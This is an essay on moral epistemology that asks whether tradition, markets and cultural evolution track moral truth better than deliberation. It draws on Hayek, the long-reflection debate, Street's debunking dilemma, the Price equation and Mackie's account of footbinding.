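# Whether Uncoordinated Social Processes Track Moral Truth Better Than Deliberation

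## Background: the dispersed-knowledge objection and the reply to it

People acquire most of their moral beliefs without anyone planning it. A child learns from her parents, who learned from theirs, that debts must be repaid and guests should be fed. Other moral beliefs come from deliberation, in which people exchange arguments to decide together what is right, as when a parliament debates capital punishment or an ethics board writes rules for research on patients. Philosophers and economists disagree about which route deserves more trust. Some hold that moral knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no deliberating body can gather it, so a society does better to rely on uncoordinated processes, whose overall results nobody plans, such as tradition, market exchange and the free spread of ideas. Critics reply that these processes keep whatever spreads, even if it isn't good.

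### Dispersed knowledge in markets and in morals

The dispute began in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners of production would need facts that nobody possesses as a whole. He allowed that experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which ship is sailing half empty, and who has surplus stock. Such facts change daily and are lost in the statistics that reach a central office. Prices still let people act on them. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, users of tin economise, and makers of substitutes expand production. The effect spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes, though hardly anyone involved knows what happened to the tin. The outcome is roughly what a single person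 with all the information might have ordered.

Hayek called a pattern of this kind, which arises from many people's actions without anyone's design, a spontaneous order. He wrote that the same problem comes up beyond markets, in language and most of our cultural inheritance, where people constantly use rules whose meaning they do not understand and so draw on knowledge they do not individually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes a 1973 passage in which he described morals, like language, as the outcome of an evolution that nobody foresaw.

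Hayek gave the full theory in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that the moral rules behind property and trade spread because the groups that happened to follow them grew in numbers and wealth. Later writers discuss this mechanism as cultural group selection. In Hayek's account, people adopted these rules unwittingly, often reluctantly, and could not have proved them valid. If he is right, a rule nobody designed may reflect the results of trials that no living person remembers. The dispersed-knowledge objection to planned moral inquiry is that a committee that rejects such a rule for lack of a stated justification may discard this knowledge without realizing it.

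How well Hayek's argument about the price of tin applies to morality depends on what moral knowledge is like. If it consists mostly of general principles, it resembles the scientific knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to well-chosen experts. If it consists mostly of knowing how a rule affects the people who live under it, those people are better placed to judge than experts. It is probably some of each. Feedback also differs, because a manufacturer who ignores the price of tin loses money within weeks, whereas a society that follows a wrong moral rule may get no comparable signal.

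### The long reflection

The objection, which Hayek raised against people who wanted to plan factories, now bears on a proposal to plan moral inquiry. The philosopher William MacAskill described this proposal, which he called the long reflection, in a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Humanity would first bring the risk of its own extinction close to zero, and would then work out what is of value before settling other stars or building civilisation to any one design. MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years while keeping as many options open as they could. He argued from past error that people today are probably making moral mistakes as serious as those of Aristotle, who gave his life to such questions and was ahead of his time on many of them, but still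 defended slavery.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) proposed the long reflection as a stage in humanity's strategy, to begin once humanity has secured its long-term survival. Its aim would be to reach a final answer about which future is best, and Ord guessed that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before making any major irreversible change. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quoted estimates ranging from centuries to millions of years. More recently, Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that some thinkers now take weeks or months seriously, on the assumption that AI systems would do much of the thinking.

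A defender of the proposal could say that it meets Hayek's point by inviting all ten billion people to the debate rather than relying on a committee. That answers only part of the objection, because a debate collects only what people can put into words. If people follow rules whose purpose they do not understand, they cannot explain that purpose, however long the debate lasts. Some of those invited may also not take part. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that reproduces Ord's definition, raises the related worry that if reflectiveness is the main qualification for finding values, the search will leave out the values of people who reflect less, and that those who do the reflecting may lose sympathy for everyone else.

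### The reply

Suppose, then, that the objection succeeds and no deliberating body can collect the moral knowledge it needs. It is tempting to conclude that people should trust what has grown up without a plan. The reply to the objection is that this does not follow:

1. An uncoordinated process retains the norms and ideas that spread in it and loses the rest.
2. The property that makes a norm or idea spread (the selection criterion of the process) need not be the property that makes it good.
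3. So the bare fact that a norm came through such a process is no reason to think it good.
4. The dispersed-knowledge objection shows, at most, that planners lack moral knowledge. It does not show that the unplanned result contains that knowledge.
5. So the objection gives no reason to trust the unplanned result.

The conclusion is modest, since it allows that planners may be as ignorant as Hayek thought and that some unplanned processes do well. The argument depends mostly on its second step, where "need not" covers a wide range of cases. The selection criterion might have nothing to do with goodness in one process and overlap with it a good deal in another.

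Defenders of the long reflection accept some overlap between the ideas that spread and the ideas that are true. Ord called truth "only one contributor" to an idea's power to spread and stick, and said it contributes more where people encourage rigorous debate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill denied that moral progress is a random walk. He thought that if history were rerun, we would probably end up with worse moral beliefs, and he counted the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy among the gains that humanity could have lost. Both men therefore see some value in inherited morality, but they think that many forces shaped it and that we cannot tell from a belief's popularity which of them were at work.

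Hayek conceded part of this. Bertrand Russell had objected that if evolutionary ethics were sound, nobody need care what course evolution took, since whatever emerged would be best. Hayek replied that he did not claim the results of group selection are "necessarily 'good'", any more than he claimed moral value for cockroaches, which have also survived a long time. In 1945 he had already denied that the price system must be the one best suited to civilisation, and said that people had stumbled on it and might have stumbled on something quite different. But he limited the concession by adding at once that civilisation as we know it could not continue without these particular traditions, and that discarding them would doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death. He thought only people who had faced those facts were likely to have any competence to consider what is right.

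That second claim, which is about consequences, may well be true. But Grant Babcock, an editor at Libertarianism.org, points out that it yields no moral conclusion without a further premise, such as that it is wrong to act in ways that increase suffering. Hayek's theory of how norms arise cannot supply that premise.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three claims about an unplanned order: that it works, that it is good, and that it is evidence of what is good. An order works if it keeps going and lets people coordinate, as when Paris gets its food although nobody plans the deliveries. Calling the order good is a moral judgment. Calling it evidence of what is good means that a person who knew only that a rule had emerged and lasted there would have some reason to think the rule right. Slavery worked, in that it persisted and organised production for centuries, but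 it was an abomination. A custom can also be good by luck, in which case its survival is weak evidence about the next custom.

Hayek's case is strongest on the claim that unplanned orders work. It supports caution about reform, because some inherited norms are, in Babcock's phrase, "load-bearing structures", and removing several at once may destroy things of value. But removing bad norms can require the same caution, so the need for it does not show that a norm is good.

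The price system supports the inference less than it first appears to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Hayek, there is no truth about what a price should be until buyers and sellers settle it, and their coordination need not track anything beyond itself. A market therefore succeeds if it coordinates people, but hardly anyone would say that a moral norm becomes right by being widely adopted.

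### Three readings of "moral truth"

The reply assumes that moral norms can be correct or incorrect, but what makes them correct is disputed. The question also concerns people who don't believe in eternal moral facts. Ord's definition of the long reflection allows for two views. Its goal is the true answer, if truth applies to morals, or otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. On a third view, what is right is what makes lives go well.

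Moral realism holds that moral truths are facts independent of anyone's attitudes. A process tracks such facts if its results would have differed had the facts differed, and it is hard to see why population growth should respond to them. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill held that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary and knowable without observation, so experience does not correct people who act wrongly. If he is right, a group with false moral beliefs could flourish indefinitely. Traditions might still match the moral facts, but the match would need an explanation.

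On another reading, the moral truth is whatever people would endorse on reflection, with good information, time to think and a hearing for those affected. Inherited norms fare better on this reading because they supply the convictions from which reflection starts. MacAskill compares the philosopher John Rawls's method to linguistics, in which a scholar derives rules from speakers' sense of what sounds right. But people also revise their initial convictions as they reflect, and a norm they hold because their neighbours hold it has not yet been through that process. Torges raises a problem for both sides, arguing that no procedure for idealising a person's values is privileged and that learning where one's reflection would end does not change what one values now. He thinks at least part of the answer is a matter of choice, which neither a tradition nor a panel of experts can make for someone.

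Hayek's case is strongest if moral truth concerns what makes lives go well. Poverty and early death are bad for people on nearly any account of welfare, and the economic historian Bruce Caldwell has suggested that Hayek may have been a kind of rule utilitarian, someone who judges rules by the consequences of following them. But in Hayek's account, rules succeed by enabling a group to "maintain more people and to displace other groups", which is different from improving welfare. A larger population can be worse off per person than a smaller one, and the welfare of the displaced groups also counts.

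So on all three readings we can ask whether what spreads is right, though the answer may differ. Only someone who rejects all three can drop the question, and MacAskill would urge even that person to hesitate, because someone who is 90 per cent sure that nothing is right or wrong still has reason to act on the 10 per cent chance that something is.

### Sandefur and Klein

Opponents of central planning can make this reply too. In December 2009 the libertarian online journal Cato Unbound ran an exchange in which four admirers of Hayek, including Caldwell, disagreed about what spontaneous order could justify. In the lead essay, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued that unless every order that persists is just, we need some standard other than spontaneity to recognise the unjust ones. His hardest case was American slavery. He wrote that it began as practice and prejudice, without any law creating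 it, and that legislation came later. The abolitionists wanted to redesign society on an abstract idea of justice, while slavery's defenders, including George Fitzhugh, appealed to the limits of human foresight.

Sandefur also denied that planned and unplanned orders differ in principle, since a company's policy looks like a plan when one considers the company alone, but like one small experiment when one considers the whole market. He overreached because, as the legal scholar John Hasnas replied, one can ask of any given order whether somebody has authority to choose for the whole of it. A firm has a person or board with that authority, and a market does not. Shifting attention from the firm to the market only changes which order is under discussion.

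The economist Daniel Klein defended Hayek differently. He suggested that by "spontaneous" Hayek often meant "freer", and that by "order" he meant coordination that a sympathetic observer would find pleasing, by standards as loose as the ones critics use to judge good prose. On this reading, Hayek's claims are true by and large. Sandefur answered in *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work*. He imagined a country of walled communities, each with its own rules, where some communities beat children or oppress minorities. Competition among the communities might select better rules, but only if residents can leave, so somebody must require every community to let them go. Sandefur asked where that principle comes from, since the competition cannot have produced it.

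Klein replied that the standard for criticizing a social order comes, proximately, from Sandefur himself, who brings his own inherited traditions with him. A critic can stand at least partly outside one system without standing outside all of them. Klein granted that planned orders are not always bad and unplanned ones not always good, but asked whether planned orders are "preponderantly" bad and unplanned ones preponderantly good. This is a better question than the one they began with, because it shifts the dispute from principle to how often a process gets things right. But nobody can answer it without a standard for counting successes. Klein's standard was liberty, which he brought from outside the process, much as Sandefur had said a Hayekian would have to.

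Hasnas came closest to describing how an unplanned order might correct itself. He admitted that such an order will be "riddled with injustice at any point in time", but argued that in a system of customary law, harsh rules cause conflicts that lead to lawsuits, which give people the chance to try other rules. Sandefur objected that unjust rules often shut out the very people who would sue, and cited a rule of nineteenth-century California's common-law courts that barred the Chinese from access to them. Hasnas fairly answered the historical point by noting that slaveholders and segregationists turned to legislation, such as the Fugitive Slave Act and the Jim Crow laws, when custom and the market no longer sustained slavery and segregation. But he also conceded that customary law can keep oppressive rules for as long as the great majority of the relevant community finds them acceptable. This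 seriously limits what anyone can learn from such an order about what is right, because its rules will then follow what most of the community already believes, and in the slave states the slaves had no say in that.

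## How to test whether a process tracks moral truth

Even with a standard for identifying successes, Klein could not settle his question by counting them, because a good record may be luck. A court that acquits every defendant is right about every innocent one, but its verdicts do not track guilt, because it would have acquitted those defendants even if they had been guilty.

Since a record is hard to score and can mislead, it makes sense to look at how the process works. Four questions cover most of what matters:

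1. Where do the variants come from? No process can spread a norm that nobody has thought of or dares to try.
2. What is the selection criterion, or what makes a variant spread?
3. How closely does that criterion go with goodness?
4. What corrects errors once a bad norm has spread?

In the customary law that Hasnas defended, new rules come from litigants and courts, and a rule lasts if few people sue over it. The link between a rule's survival and its goodness therefore depends on whether the people it harms can get into court, and so does the correction of errors. This is why it mattered that California's courts shut out the Chinese.

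### The Price equation

An equation from population genetics makes the third question more precise. George Price derived it in 1970 to describe natural selection, but it holds for anything that leaves copies, including norms:

Δḡ = Cov(w, g)/w̄ + E(wΔg)/w̄

Here g is the moral worth of a norm, on any scale, and w is the number of people who hold the norm in the next round for each person who holds it now. A bar marks an average, so ḡ is the average worth of the norms in circulation, and Δḡ is the change in that average over one round.

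The first term on the right describes selection. The covariance, Cov(w, g), is the average of w times g minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if better norms tend to leave more copies and negative if worse ones do. The second term describes how norms change as people pass them on, since people mishear norms, reinterpret them and sometimes deliberately improve them. Δg is the difference between a norm's worth and the worth of its copies, and E(wΔg) averages that difference, giving more weight to norms that leave more copies. Dividing by w̄ adjusts for growth in the total number of copies.

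Suppose two norms start out equally common. The good one (g = 1) leaves 0.9 copies per round (w = 0.9) and the bad one (g = 0) leaves 1.1 (w = 1.1). People copy both faithfully, so the second term is zero. The average of w is 1. The average of w times g is half of 0.9, or 0.45, and the product of the averages is 0.50, so the covariance is −0.05. Average worth falls from 0.50 to 0.45 in one round and to about 0.12 after ten. The bad norm might spread just because it is easier to teach, even if nobody prefers it for being bad.

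Correction can offset the loss. After the first round, 55 per cent of people hold the bad norm, and if one in eleven of them reconsiders and switches, average worth returns to 0.50. If people abandon the good norm at the same rate, though, the average recovers only to about 0.46, so reconsidering helps much less when holders of the good norm are as likely to switch as holders of the bad one. Theorists of cultural evolution use the term "guided variation" for changes that people make with foresight. In their review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, Brownstein and Kelly count explicit moral reasoning, which supplies new norms for selection to filter, as guided variation.

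The equation is true by definition. It does not explain why some norms leave more copies than others, and someone has to supply the values of g. A positive covariance also does not show that the process tracks moral truth. If the norm leaving 1.1 copies had been the good one, the same process would have raised average worth to 0.55. The process spreads whatever is easy to teach, and someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether the norm that spread was the good one.

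Tracking is hard to define if moral truths are necessary. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2019) points out in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that it then makes doubtful sense to ask what people would have believed had a moral truth been false. If slavery is wrong in every possible world, there is no world in which to run the test. Cofnas instead asks whether explaining why people hold a belief requires assuming that it is true. For comparing processes, it may be simpler to vary the norms and leave the truth alone. The test would then be whether, when people put a better and a worse norm into the same process, the better one tends to win for a reason that would carry over to other pairs.

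### Street's dilemma

A debunking argument gives a reason to think that a process does not track moral truth. Its premises are that the process explains why someone holds a belief and that the process has no connection with the belief's truth. Its conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. In the best-known version, the process is natural selection.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues that natural selection has pervasively shaped human values. Creatures that cared for their young and returned favours left many more descendants than those that saw a danger to their lives as a reason to seek it out. The influence is indirect, because people inherit basic tendencies rather than finished moral judgments, and they can reject some of those tendencies on reflection. But if humans had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs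 that are not their own, their considered morality would presumably be very different too.

Street then asks moral realists how these pressures relate to the moral facts. If they are unrelated, most moral judgments are probably false, because forming them has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, which would get a boat there only by chance.

The alternative is that there is a relation, presumably because seeing the moral truth helped our ancestors to survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, people who judged that they should care for their children had more surviving children because they acted on that judgment, whether or not it was true. This also explains tendencies that many people now reject on reflection, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist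 can hardly explain that tendency by saying that our ancestors saw a moral truth.

The argument does not apply to ordinary factual beliefs, because we can't explain why it was useful to believe that a fire was near without supposing that there often was one.

Street adds that the same dilemma could be raised about any influence on moral belief that is large enough and is better explained by something other than its tracking moral truth. Culture's influence is obviously large enough. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the process, and the one Hayek describes seems to meet it. If the rules of property spread because the groups that followed them grew, they would have spread whether or not property was just. Anyone who defends tradition by appeal to cultural group selection has therefore supplied half of a debunking argument against it.

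Power is another possible explanation for a society's norms. In his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), Cofnas argues that majority coalitions in early human bands deliberately imposed norms that served the common good as they saw it. He also argues that the norms that prevail in a society depend largely on the balance of power among its factions. He allows that such rule-makers could have tracked moral truth if they had grasped some of it by reason, but argues that they probably didn't.

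### Third factors and constructivism

Realists can reply to Street without disputing her history. The philosopher David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes the real challenge to be explaining why moral beliefs correlate with independent moral truths. Two things can correlate without either causing the other if a third factor explains both. Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed people towards beliefs that help them survive, so on this assumption it also pushed them towards beliefs that are at least roughly true, even though the moral facts didn't cause those beliefs. He calls this a pre-established harmony.

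No one can assess whether a process leads to the truth in some domain without assuming something about that domain. It is therefore less damaging than it looks that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to vindicate moral beliefs, and that he believes survival is good because of the same evolutionary history. The greater weakness is that the third-factor reply works only for particular kinds of norm. Norms against poisoning wells and norms of helping the sick keep people alive, but a norm of raiding weaker neighbours may also keep a group alive. In terms of the Price equation, a defender of a tradition has to name the factor that makes the covariance positive and show that it was operating when the norm in question spread.

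Street's own response is to give up realism. On a constructivist view, what a person has reason to do depends on which of her values would survive scrutiny in light of all the others. Many of her starting values came from natural selection, and moral truth depends on those values, so it is no coincidence that the two overlap. A person can still be wrong by her own standards, for example if her hostility to outsiders would not survive that scrutiny. A drawback is that creatures with different starting values would have different moral truths, and a lion-like species might make no error in approving of infanticide.

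If moral truth concerns what makes lives go well, it is easier to see how it could affect which norms spread, because hunger and injury are natural facts that affect survival. Street replies that a realist who says goodness is identical to some natural property, regardless of anyone's attitudes, must still explain how people came to pick out the right property. That objection is serious for metaethics, but it matters less to someone who already accepts that hunger is bad and wants to know whether a given process tends to reduce it.

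### Moral progress as evidence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that moral opinion has long been moving towards liberalism, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. If debunkers were right about every moral belief, one might expect moral opinion to drift instead. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half were when Huemer wrote. He thinks these changes cannot be due to chance, because they fit a single moral outlook, have run in one direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He also thinks genes cannot explain them, since the changes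 in American racial attitudes in the 1960s did not come from changes in the population's genes.

Huemer's explanation is that liberalism is true and people are slowly finding this out, not that injustice itself exerts a physical force. He says that at any time some people see their society's errors a little better than their neighbours do, though rarely completely. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but would not extend this to atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so opinion shifts, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

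Cofnas accepts much of the trend but explains it without moral truth. Most people have always disliked being bullied, enslaved or attacked, and they push back when they can. He cites anthropological evidence that nomadic foragers allow no man to give orders to another, and infers that liberal norms within the group, at least among men, are older than kings. Hierarchy came with farming, because large militarised societies destroyed or absorbed their neighbours, and the modern trend is partly a return to those earlier norms. One group's success also encourages others. For example, Elizabeth Freeman, who was enslaved in Massachusetts, heard the new state constitution's words about equality in 1780, sued for her freedom and won. As life becomes safer, people also grow more sensitive to violence and more ready to empathise. Cofnas holds that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks objective moral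 truth. He argues that natural selection explains empathy, and that when groups promote moral beliefs that serve their interests, the one with the most social and political influence prevails.

A third possibility is that there is no trend to explain. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a culture's values as 26 dials and considers the hypothesis that they move at random. People would still think they see progress, because they judge the past by their current values. If the dials move at random, no setting should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and run in both directions across cultures. If history bends towards moral truth, cultures should tend to move towards certain settings and stay near them. Schwitzgebel proposes checking this by surveying many cultures across centuries or millennia, but admits that this would be difficult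 to do well.

Such a survey can measure whether values converge without showing whether they converge on anything good. It could not decide between Huemer and Cofnas, because both predict convergence and disagree only about what drives it. If Cofnas is right, concern should spread first to people who can make trouble or whom the powerful know personally, and more slowly to everyone else. The American revolutionaries demanded equality for themselves but not for their slaves, and the French revolutionaries left out women. Cofnas also cites a 2017 survey in which 57 per cent of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, which takes less than 1 per cent of the federal budget. Huemer can explain these cases too, because he thinks reformers rarely see the whole truth at once. Self-interest does not easily explain concern for animals, which cannot protest, so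 Cofnas must explain it by empathy.

Hard times might be a better test of the two accounts. According to Brownstein and Kelly, Buchanan and Powell's theory is that people become more inclusive when they feel safe and turn against outsiders when they feel threatened. If liberal values depend on security in this way, a long period of danger should reverse them. Moral knowledge should be more durable, just as people do not forget the age of the Earth when they become poor. Huemer might answer that fear distorts judgment in any subject. Still, he wrote that democracy appeared poised to take over the globe, and a realist who predicts progress over centuries can explain almost any setback as part of a slow process.

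Hanno Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, takes a position between the two. He argues that the filters through which societies pass on their norms are biased towards improvement, so progress is real and likely to continue. In his view, this progress doesn't require moral facts independent of human minds. He also disputes the evidence for convergence because, he says, societies always agreed about a great deal.

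Cofnas seems to have blocked Huemer's inference from convergence to realism, because a trend that both sides predict is not evidence for either. His objection matters less on other readings of moral truth. If what is right is what makes lives go well, then a process in which people resist whatever makes their own lives miserable tracks moral truth fairly well, provided that power is spread widely enough for their resistance to have an effect. For example, a slave's wish to be free is excellent evidence that slavery makes lives go badly, even if the wish is self-interested.

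### Substitutes for an answer key

Huemer's argument shows how easy it is to assume the correct moral answers when testing whether a process tracks them. He calls the liberal trend progress, and most of his readers will agree, but the trend shaped their moral views. An engineer can test a thermometer against a better one, but ethics has only partial substitutes for such a standard, and each can fail in its own way.

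One test is reflective endorsement, or what people still approve of after informed reflection. For a constructivist, this is close to moral truth itself. But nobody has completed that reflection, so in practice researchers have to extrapolate from how opinions change as people learn more. If support for a punishment falls whenever people see it carried out, that counts against the punishment. Another problem is that people who grew up under a norm may keep endorsing it because they cannot imagine living without it.

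The testimony of those affected is more direct. Cofnas reports that a Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting and did not want to kill any more, but could not trust the others. An Auyana man in New Guinea said life was better since the government came, because he could leave his house in the morning without fear of being shot. An observer who had only counted battles might have concluded that these societies approved of war. Testimony can reveal a harmful equilibrium, a practice that people keep up only because nobody can safely stop alone. But slaveholders could also testify about what they would lose through abolition, and a thief's complaint about prison does not show that theft should go unpunished. Some people defend what hurts them, as many mothers defended footbinding. Others are too frightened to speak, and animals and future people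 cannot testify.

A third substitute is agreement between independent lines of inquiry. If two traditions that had little contact reach the same norm from different premises, a shared mistake is less likely. The weight of a majority's agreement depends on how reliable its members are and whether they err independently. No two human traditions are fully independent, since all began with the same evolved tendencies. Street's theory predicts, for example, that they would agree that parents should favour their own children. Agreement is stronger evidence when it runs against a known bias. Huemer makes this point about the moral equality of persons, which neither genes nor group loyalty would lead one to expect. Cofnas would answer that the self-interest of the weak favours belief in equality, so here too one has to look for biases on both sides.

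The last substitute is to check for errors in the factual beliefs that support a norm. Courts in early modern Europe tortured suspected witches to make them name other witches, and one needs no moral theory to see that the belief in witches was false. Street's dilemma does not apply to factual beliefs, so this check depends less than the others on the values under examination. Sauer gives a modern example, in which scientific findings about supposed differences between groups undermine old prejudices. The check cannot show that a norm is right, and finding a false belief does not always discredit the norm. A dietary rule that people follow for fear of a god, for example, may still protect them from disease. People can also find a new justification once the old one fails. Research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which Huemer cites, suggests that moral reasoning often comes after the verdict.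 If a norm's supporters keep replacing their reasons without changing their conclusion, they probably did not reach it through those reasons.

Of the four standards, factual error gives the firmest results, followed by testimony, at least where welfare is at stake. Reflective endorsement covers more ground but comes closer to assuming what it is meant to test. Someone could reasonably ask what standard justifies this ranking, then what justifies that standard, with no obvious end. In practice, it helps that the four standards fail in different ways. A norm that rests on a false belief, that its victims hate, and that loses support as people learn more about it is very probably wrong.

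### Deliberators have the same history

Street argues that debunking arguments apply to reflection as well as tradition, which would be a problem for the planners of a long reflection. She denies that reflection can correct for the influence of natural selection, as a realist might hope, because a person has to judge each value by other values with the same history. If all our values are contaminated, she writes, reflection amounts to sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

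This applies to any panel, parliament or debate among ten billion people. The participants learned their morals from parents and neighbours before they joined, and what they learned partly determines which arguments convince them. Deliberation also has its own selection criteria. Whoever appoints an ethics board usually chooses members for their credentials, and the arguments that prevail are the ones those members find persuasive.

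A debunking argument that discredits all moral beliefs can't help us choose between processes, because it lowers confidence in each of them equally. A useful argument discredits some beliefs more than others. Huemer welcomes an evolutionary debunking of the belief that outsiders matter less, since he thinks it strengthens the case for equality. Similarly, a critic of a tradition has to show that some bias is stronger there than it would be among people deliberating, or that deliberators are more likely to catch it.

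Deliberators are sometimes more reliable than the custom they are judging. They can check whether witches exist, and Street's argument gives them no reason to doubt that they can. They can also ask the people affected by a norm what it is like to live under it, and notice when two of their own convictions conflict. But if a panel does none of this, and its members all come from the class that benefits from the norm, there is little reason to think it is more reliable than the custom.

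## Judging norms that have survived for a long time

Whether a panel should overrule an old custom depends partly on how much the custom's age counts in its favour. Survival is evidence that a norm is good if good norms are more likely to survive than bad ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of good norms last through any given century, but only 60 per cent of bad ones do. Someone who starts out thinking a norm is equally likely to be good or bad should put the odds that it is good at 3 to 2 after it has lasted one century, and at more than 7 to 1 after five.

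This calculation treats each century as a new test that bad norms are more likely than good ones to fail. If something protects good and bad norms equally, both survive at the same rate and the odds stay even. A thousand-year-old norm then deserves no more trust than a new one. Judging an old norm therefore requires knowing what would happen to people who dropped it, and why.

### Hidden functions and group selection

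The preparation of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, illustrates the case for deferring to long-lived norms. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves enough poison to cause harm over years. A sensible cook who tested the steps one at a time would drop most of them, and her family would fall ill too late for anyone to connect the illness with the change.

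Some moral norms may have hidden functions too. A rule that hunters must share their meat might seem unfair to the best hunter, but it could keep everyone, including him, alive through a run of bad luck.

Cultural group selection, which Hayek relied on, would explain how such a rule could spread without anyone understanding it. Besides growing faster, the groups that follow it may conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Smith (2020) reviews the theory in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* and calls the evidence for it irrefutable in some cases. Larger and better organised groups with better technology have displaced smaller ones throughout history, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers. But a group that wins because it has ploughs also spreads its other customs, such as those about marriage, which may not have helped it win.

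In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), the economist Viktor Vanberg raised a more basic objection to Hayek's version, that Hayek never shows why a rule that benefits the group should prevail when individuals do better by breaking it. Smith discusses an example with two neighbouring groups. In the stronger group, religious people make some sacrifices to help each other. But anyone in that group who accepts help and gives none does better than the people who give, so selfishness should spread there before the group can benefit from its advantage.

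Something has to hold the rule in place in the meantime, and the two candidates are conformism and punishment. Conformism is a tendency to do what most people nearby are doing. Smith finds little sign of it in experiments on cooperation. People who copy others in these experiments tend to copy whoever earns the most, and the top earners are usually the most selfish players.

### Punishment can preserve almost any rule

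In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the theory of cultural evolution, published *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The words in brackets matter here because punishment can also sustain useless rules. Suppose obeying a useless rule leaves each villager 2 units worse off, while breaking it brings an expected penalty of 5. Everyone obeys because they lose 3 units less that way, and a village of 100 people loses 200 units in total for nothing. If the expected penalty falls in proportion to the number of villagers willing to punish, people are still better off obeying as long as more than 40 per cent are willing, so the rule can survive even when most villagers would not punish anyone for breaking it.

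Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing rule-breakers benefits the whole group, so people who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Boyd and Richerson's explanation for why people punish anyway was that group members also punish anyone who fails to punish. Once everybody obeys, there is hardly anyone left to punish, so being willing to punish is only a small burden.

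If the village had started with the opposite rule, the same penalty would have kept that one in place, so the rule's survival inside the village is no evidence that it is good. Defenders of cultural group selection accept this. They hold that punishment keeps each group's rules stable and competition between groups then favours the better sets of rules. Then all the evidence for a norm that people enforce in this way has to come from the competition. A traditionalist would need to show that groups with different rules competed, and that this particular rule affected who won.

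People can also punish more than is good for the group. In experiments described in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups whose members could punish for free sometimes punished defectors so heavily that they earned less than groups whose members had to pay a cent to punish.

A useless rule may also acquire a function. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (Salahshour, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which people first decide whether to make a sacrifice. Others then take that decision into account when they meet in a second game, such as a conflict over who should give way. The sacrifice can become a norm because it helps people settle the second game. Whether it does depends on how much people give up, not on whether anyone benefits. So a hidden function isn't enough to justify a norm, because a harmless signal might have served the same function.

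### Footbinding

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, reports that when a girl was about six to eight, her family bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot tightly, day and night, until it was about four inches long. The first 6 to 10 years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten did not survive. In 1835 between 50 and 80 per cent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. Mothers carried on the practice, even in some families that thought it useless, because a daughter needed bound feet to marry properly.

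Mackie thinks that footbinding began at the imperial court, as a way for men with many consorts to keep them faithful, and spread downwards as families competed to marry their daughters into higher ranks. This account of its origin is partly conjecture, but his explanation of why footbinding lasted does not depend on it. Some invented numbers make that explanation clearer.

Suppose that, where footbinding is customary, parents value the prospects of a daughter with natural feet at 10 if she marries and 0 if she doesn't. A daughter with bound feet always marries, but pain and lameness reduce the value of her prospects to 6. If a share p of families accept natural feet, and a natural-footed daughter's chance of marrying equals p, then leaving her feet unbound is worth 10p. This exceeds 6 only if p is above 0.6, so a family acting alone will stop binding only if more than 60 per cent of families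 accept natural feet. If none do, every family binds and gets 6, whereas if all do, nobody binds and every family gets 10. Everyone prefers the second outcome, but no family can reach it alone, which makes footbinding a harmful equilibrium.

The way out of footbinding came from a society that missionaries founded for their converts in 1874. It borrowed the idea of a public pledge from the American campaign against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was crucial because it gave the daughters potential husbands. If a fifth of families merely become willing to accept natural feet, a natural-footed daughter's prospects are worth only 2. If the sons in those families can marry only natural-footed women, the daughters' prospects are worth nearly 10. An association needs enough families for their children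 to find partners among themselves, which may be far fewer than 60 per cent of the country.

Campaigners also told people that nobody else in the world bound girls' feet, and explained the harm that binding did. In the model, if parents come to value a bound daughter's prospects at 4 instead of 6, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. Such a campaign can change many people's minds before it changes any behaviour, so an observer who looked only at behaviour would think the custom was as popular as ever.

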